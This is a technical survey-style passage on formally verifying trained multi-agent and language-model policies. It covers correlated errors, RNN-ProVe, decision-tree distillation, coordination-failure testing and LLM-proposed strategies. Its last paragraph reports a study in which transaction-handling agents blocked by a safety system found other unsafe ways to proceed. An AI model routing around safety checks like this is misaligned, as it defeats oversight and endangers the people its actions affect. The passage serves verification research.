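| Question | Who still has a choice | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Could A enforce φ? | all agents | game |
| Do A's policies enforce φ against every opponent? | A's opponents | Markov decision process |
| Does φ hold under the policies that all agents follow? | nobody | Markov chain |

If we fix A's policies in the game, we get a Markov decision process, in which only the opponents still choose and each of their joint actions leads to a probability distribution over next states. If we fix the opponents' policies too, only chance remains, and we get a Markov chain.

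Suppose each robot in the gate game picks the open gate with probability 0.99 when it is the left gate and 0.91 when it is the right, and their errors are independent. The robots still have the ability to get through with probability 1, but their actual policies guarantee only 0.91², or about 0.83, because agent 3 can always open the right gate. If agent 3 instead flips a fair coin to choose the gate, they get through with probability 0.90.

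If A's policies enforce φ against every opponent, then A has the ability to enforce φ, and φ holds against any particular opponents. Neither converse holds. Testing agents against one set of opponents therefore gives no worst-case guarantee, and a proof of ability does not establish how good the trained policies are.

Once the policies are fixed, we no longer have to search for a uniform strategy, because a policy that computes its action from what the agent sees is uniform by construction. We can assume the worst case, in which the opponents see everything. If the policies use finite memory, a checker can compute the worst-case probability in time polynomial in the number of states, even in games where the search for a strategy is undecidable.

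But alternating simulation is less helpful once a trained robot's policy is fixed. To prove an ability, we could match the abstract move "go" with whichever concrete action worked. Now the robot has only one mixed action in each state, so the abstract model has to reproduce that action's results, including the mistakes.

### Two robots that are right 95% of the time

Now suppose each robot picks the open gate with probability 0.95, whichever gate it is, so Agent 3's choice no longer matters. We still can't tell how often the robots get through, because that depends on how often they err in the same round.

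| The robots err together | Two robots, one round | Two robots, ten rounds | Twenty robots, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| as rarely as possible | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |
| as often as independent errors would | 0.9025 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| always | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The ten-round figures are the probabilities that the team gets through every round, assuming the rounds are independent. The zero in the last column is for the case where exactly one of the twenty robots errs in each round. Each robot would pass 95% of its individual tests, but the team would never get through.

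We cannot distinguish these rows by testing each robot alone. The best lower bound such tests justify is 1 minus the sum of the error rates, which is 0.90 for two robots and 0 for twenty. To get a better bound, we have to test the robots together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives lower bounds on the reliability of a whole system of AI agents without assuming that they fail independently.

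Shared errors help the robots because both of them have to be right. If one correct robot were enough, shared errors would hurt, because both robots would fail in 5% of rounds with fully shared errors, 20 times the 0.25% with independent ones. Assuming independent errors can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of success, depending on the property.

An opponent can also exploit shared errors. Suppose agent 3 lights the gate with one of twenty lamps, and both robots always misread the gate under one of these lamps but never under the others. In tests where the lamp is chosen at random, each robot is right 95% of the time, and both are right at the same time in 95% of tests. But agent 3 can use the bad lamp in every round, so the robots can guarantee nothing.

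### How often language models fail together

Most of the recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested them on 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Three observers using copies of the same model judged the same teammate. All three were wrong together far more often than independent errors would predict, mainly because some teammates were hard for any model to judge. A statistical model that includes only the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Using different models for the observers removes the shared errors caused by having the same model, but not those caused by hard-to-judge teammates.

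Other studies also find that agents' errors are correlated. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents erred independently. According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), correlations are often stronger between models of the same family, and when agents debate or pass answers along a chain rather than answer separately. They were also much stronger on two benchmarks of factual questions than on three others that included school mathematics, so a correlation measured on one task may not hold for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about correlated failures in deployed systems.

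Errors can also be correlated from one round to the next. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that language-model agents' reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, and attributes this to positive correlation between steps. But at a fixed error rate, positive correlation usually makes a run without errors more likely. If our robots shared a camera that was broken all day with probability 0.05 and otherwise worked all day, they would get through all ten rounds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60. A more plausible explanation for the faster decline is that the error rate rises during a task.

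### Policies that remember

The models in the table at the start of this section assume that a policy's action depends only on the current state. If a policy also depends on the past, we can add its memory to the state. This is easy for the two warehouse robots from the first section, which needed one bit to record the last loading bay. A recurrent network's memory is a vector of real numbers, called the hidden state, so adding it to the state would usually make the model infinite.

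*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) instead estimates how many of the possible hidden states lead to a bad decision. Its method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps.

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a classifier to recognize the hidden states that can occur in a given situation.
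3. For the situation to be checked, sample hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of them and count how often it picks an undesired action.

The classifier makes the estimate much more accurate. In a 4 × 4 grid world where an agent should avoid obstacles, sampling without it gave an average violation rate of 23.9%, because most random hidden states could never occur. RNN-ProVe gave 1.42%, close to the exact figure of 1.44%, which a much slower method computed. The slower method took over 17 minutes on an 8 × 8 grid and did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid. The sampling step of RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second in each case.

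The error margin has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty of that measurement, and the sampling error of the final count. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last two. For example, if the measured error rate is 1% and we allow 2 percentage points for each of the other two parts, the total margin is 5 points. About 10,400 samples for each of those two parts are then enough for 99.9% confidence. The guarantee depends on the classifier's test data being representative of the hidden states it judges later.

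Marzari and Marchesini also tested two agents that should both push when they stand in front of a box. At 99% confidence, the estimated violation rate was 1.18% ± 1.76 points on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% ± 2.12 points on a 20 × 20 grid. The margins are larger than the estimates, so the true rate on the larger grid could be anywhere from 0 to 3.85%.

For several agents, RNN-ProVe reports only the error rate of the worst one. It therefore doesn't measure joint failure, even though the pushing task is cooperative. For our two robots, it would report 5%, although they jam in 5% to 10% of rounds. If the worse of the two pushing agents errs in 1.73% of cases, at least one of them could err in twice as many.

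The rate is also a share of possible hidden states rather than of actual decisions, so a hidden state that occurs every day counts as much as one that occurs once a year. Because the rate concerns one decision at a time, it is not enough to verify a whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can add up to a failure even if the policy passes a check at every step.

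### Replacing networks with decision trees

Another approach, called distillation, replaces the policy with a simpler one, called a surrogate, that a model checker can read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies distillation to the policies of simulated drones that search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the drones can send each other one of 128 messages at each step.

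1. Record 100,000 decisions made by the networks, and describe each situation by 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. For each drone, train a decision tree that predicts the network's action from these features.
3. Translate the trees into a Markov chain. Each drone usually takes the action its tree predicts, and otherwise a random one, with probabilities estimated from separate data.
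4. Check the drones in pairs, with a statistical model in place of the other drones, and add up the collision probabilities of all pairs.

The sum in the last step is an upper bound on the probability of any collision, whether or not the collisions of different pairs are independent. But the bound is only as accurate as the model of the other drones.

With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 new cases, compared with only 78.2% without the extra features. A fixed list of messages also helped, as agreement was about 85% for two kinds of policy that send lists of real numbers instead.

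Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties in probabilistic CTL, which replaces the path quantifiers of CTL with bounds on probabilities. The trees satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety properties. For example, the collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees failed the other two because the drones found all three targets with a probability of 43.8%, below the required 50%, and specialized in different roles less often than required.

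To extend these results from the trees to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound like the one for approximate relations. If a surrogate disagrees with the policy with probability ε at each step, and the surrogate causes a collision within H steps with probability p, then the policy does so with probability at most p + Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, so the bound exceeds 1 and does not constrain the probability. The bound is even weaker with five drones, because any of the five trees can disagree with its policy.

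Proving that the networks collide in less than 1% of episodes would require Hε to be at most 0.007, which means the trees could disagree with the networks at most once in about 28,600 steps. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 new steps without a disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal's method is the only one from 2026 in this section that bounds the error between a surrogate and a trained policy, but the bound is too weak to use. RNN-ProVe avoids the problem by running the network itself.

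The bound also leaves out errors in the model of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that these could change the collision probability of each pair by up to 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the changes could add up to 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below 1%. More data or probability intervals could reduce this problem. They have not yet tried intervals, but expect them to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

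The best evidence for the networks comes from simulating them directly. The drones they controlled collided in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points at 95% confidence. The trees and the networks differed by at most 0.6 points on the safety properties tested this way, but by 4.4 points on finding all targets. Most disagreements happened where several drones were close enough to communicate, but only 7% happened when a collision was near, which may explain why the safety results were so similar.

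This simulation estimates, without using the trees, how often the drones collide when the networks control them. The trees are still useful for explaining why the drones act as they do and for checking what would happen under other assumptions.

### Opponents and situations that training missed

The drones have no opponents, and the results assume that they start at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal point out that the drones could be less safe if they started close together or if an adversary chose their positions. Their program can repeat the check for other starting positions without new trees. But the 97.9% agreement between the trees and the networks comes from ordinary episodes, so someone would first have to measure it in the new situations.

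Agents trained with one kind of opponent face the same problem when they meet another. As with recorded play, the best solution is to let the opponents take any available action and compute the policy's action in every state they can bring about. A checker can run a network even on states that never occurred in training, because a network produces an output for any input, but a surrogate or statistical model is reliable only on the states its data covers.

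If there are too many states for this, we can still search for failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for cases where agents make incompatible choices, although each does what it considers best. For example, if agent 3 opened both gates and the robots had to use the same one, they could jam even if each had a good reason for its choice.

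The DisQ method works for agents that learn to estimate the total future reward of each action. Agents that share a reward should estimate about the same total for their best actions. If one agent estimates 100 and another 20, at least one of them is wrong. DisQ adds up these differences for all pairs of agents at a possible starting state, and runs a test from that state only if the sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold, estimated from 25 trial episodes, is the level that about 10% of starting states exceed.

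In one task, an agent that can't move has to tell another which landmark to go to. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, while DisQ combined with a genetic algorithm that searches for bad starting states found 1,008 in 4,444. DisQ does not always help. For one group of three agents, random testing selected episodes with significantly higher rewards with DisQ than without it. DisQ also considers only the starting state, so it can miss disagreements that develop later.

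A failure in this experiment is any episode whose reward is among the lowest 5% under random testing, which explains the figure of 1,250. The experiment can therefore show that agents did badly, but not whether poor coordination was the cause. The failure rate among the selected episodes, about 23%, is not an estimate of how often the agents fail in ordinary use, because DisQ deliberately picks difficult cases. A failure disproves a guarantee that covers all starting states, but such a guarantee could still be false if testing finds no failures.

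### When agents keep learning

Retraining changes a policy, so results about the old policy no longer apply. A result for a Markov chain, which fixes every agent's policy, no longer applies when any agent's policy changes, including an opponent's. A guarantee that A's policies work against every opponent no longer applies only when the policy of a member of A changes. A proof that A has an ability remains valid in both cases because it depends on the game, not on any agent's policy.

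The simplest solution is to repeat the check after each update. This took 52 minutes with five drones and almost four hours with seven, not counting the time to train new trees. If an update is small, we may be able to keep part of the old guarantee. For example, if the new joint policy acts differently from the old one with probability at most 0.001 in every state, the guaranteed probability falls by at most 0.01 over ten rounds. But the condition has to hold in every state the opponents can bring about, so comparing the policies on a sample of states is again not enough.

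*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) argues that checking a policy only after training is unsuitable for agents that keep adapting. Current estimates of an abstract model's accuracy typically assume that the data distribution stays fixed. For example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a main corridor might later discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

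Delgrange proposes that agents update their model's error estimates while they learn, and treat rarely visited areas as uncertified. Another option is safe policy improvement, in which an agent accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in every model consistent with the data. The work is a research agenda and has no experiments. Delgrange notes that existing methods for safe policy improvement need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

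### Having a language model propose the strategy

We can also avoid the question of what a trained policy does by using machine learning only to find a strategy, which a model checker then verifies. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, do this with the language model Qwen3-32B. They use NatATL, a version of ATL in which a strategy has to be a short list of rules. For a robot in the gate game, such a list could be:

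1. If the left gate is open, pick left.
2. Otherwise, pick right.

A formula limits the total size of the coalition's rules to k. Earlier checkers search through all possible lists of rules, and the number of lists grows exponentially with k. Aruta and colleagues instead give a language model a description of the game and ask it for a strategy. A checker then tests the strategy against all possible replies. If the strategy fails, the language model gets an explanation and can try once more.

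In a test with 1,411 games, the language model proposed a losing strategy in 41 cases. In another 72, it found no valid strategy although an ordinary ATL check showed that the coalition could win. This gives an accuracy of 92%. The ATL check ignores the size limit, so some of the 72 games may have no strategy that is short enough. The accuracy figure also excludes 51 cases in which the model's answer was cut off. Counting these as errors would lower it to 89%.

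The accuracy doesn't affect the reliability of a positive answer, because the checker has verified every accepted strategy. But if the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist. The largest reported game had 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents, and took about 200 seconds. An earlier tool timed out with 14 states and three agents. These games are still tiny compared with those ordinary ATL checkers can handle, because the whole game description has to fit into the model's prompt.

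An accepted strategy proves that the coalition can enforce the result. It guarantees that result against every opponent if the agents follow its rules exactly, but guarantees nothing about agents that have already learned other policies.

### Language models as the agents

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks language models that act alone. Its tool prompts the language model with a description of the current state to get an action, then adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this until it finds no new states. The prompt includes nothing from earlier steps and the random seed is fixed, so the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The result is a finite Markov chain, for which a model checker can compute exact probabilities.

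The tests covered five small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to cross an icy 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. A player moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The fifth model had a probability of 0 of falling into a hole, but it also never reaches the goal. The tool found only four reachable states for it, and every path to the goal passes through at least seven cells. Its numbers of states and transitions exactly match those of a player who always tries to move up and therefore slides back and forth along the top row. The certificate is correct, but it covers only whether the model avoids the holes, not whether it reaches the goal.

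Today's best models would probably do much better on such tasks, but the method would still have the same limits. It must query the language model separately for every state, and the largest completed test, with 691 states, took over 11 minutes. Most language-model agents also receive a record of their previous steps, so each history counts as a separate state. With ten possible outcomes at each step, there are a million histories after six steps. The result also applies only to the chosen random seed. To cover all seeds, the tool would need the probabilities of the model's possible answers, which its software did not provide.

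For teams of language models, there is even less. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only two verified systems with several agents, and both represented the whole system as a single automaton and checked its runs with LTL or CTL. Neither used ATL or any other game-theoretic concept.

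*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known use of strategic logics to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. It checks individual messages during the negotiation, which is faster than model checking but does not cover every possible negotiation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) deals with errors caused by several agents reading and changing the same data. It also bounds how often agents disagree, but the bound is weaker than Hoeffding's inequality would give.

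Checking individual messages or actions may not ensure that the whole task is completed safely and correctly. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.
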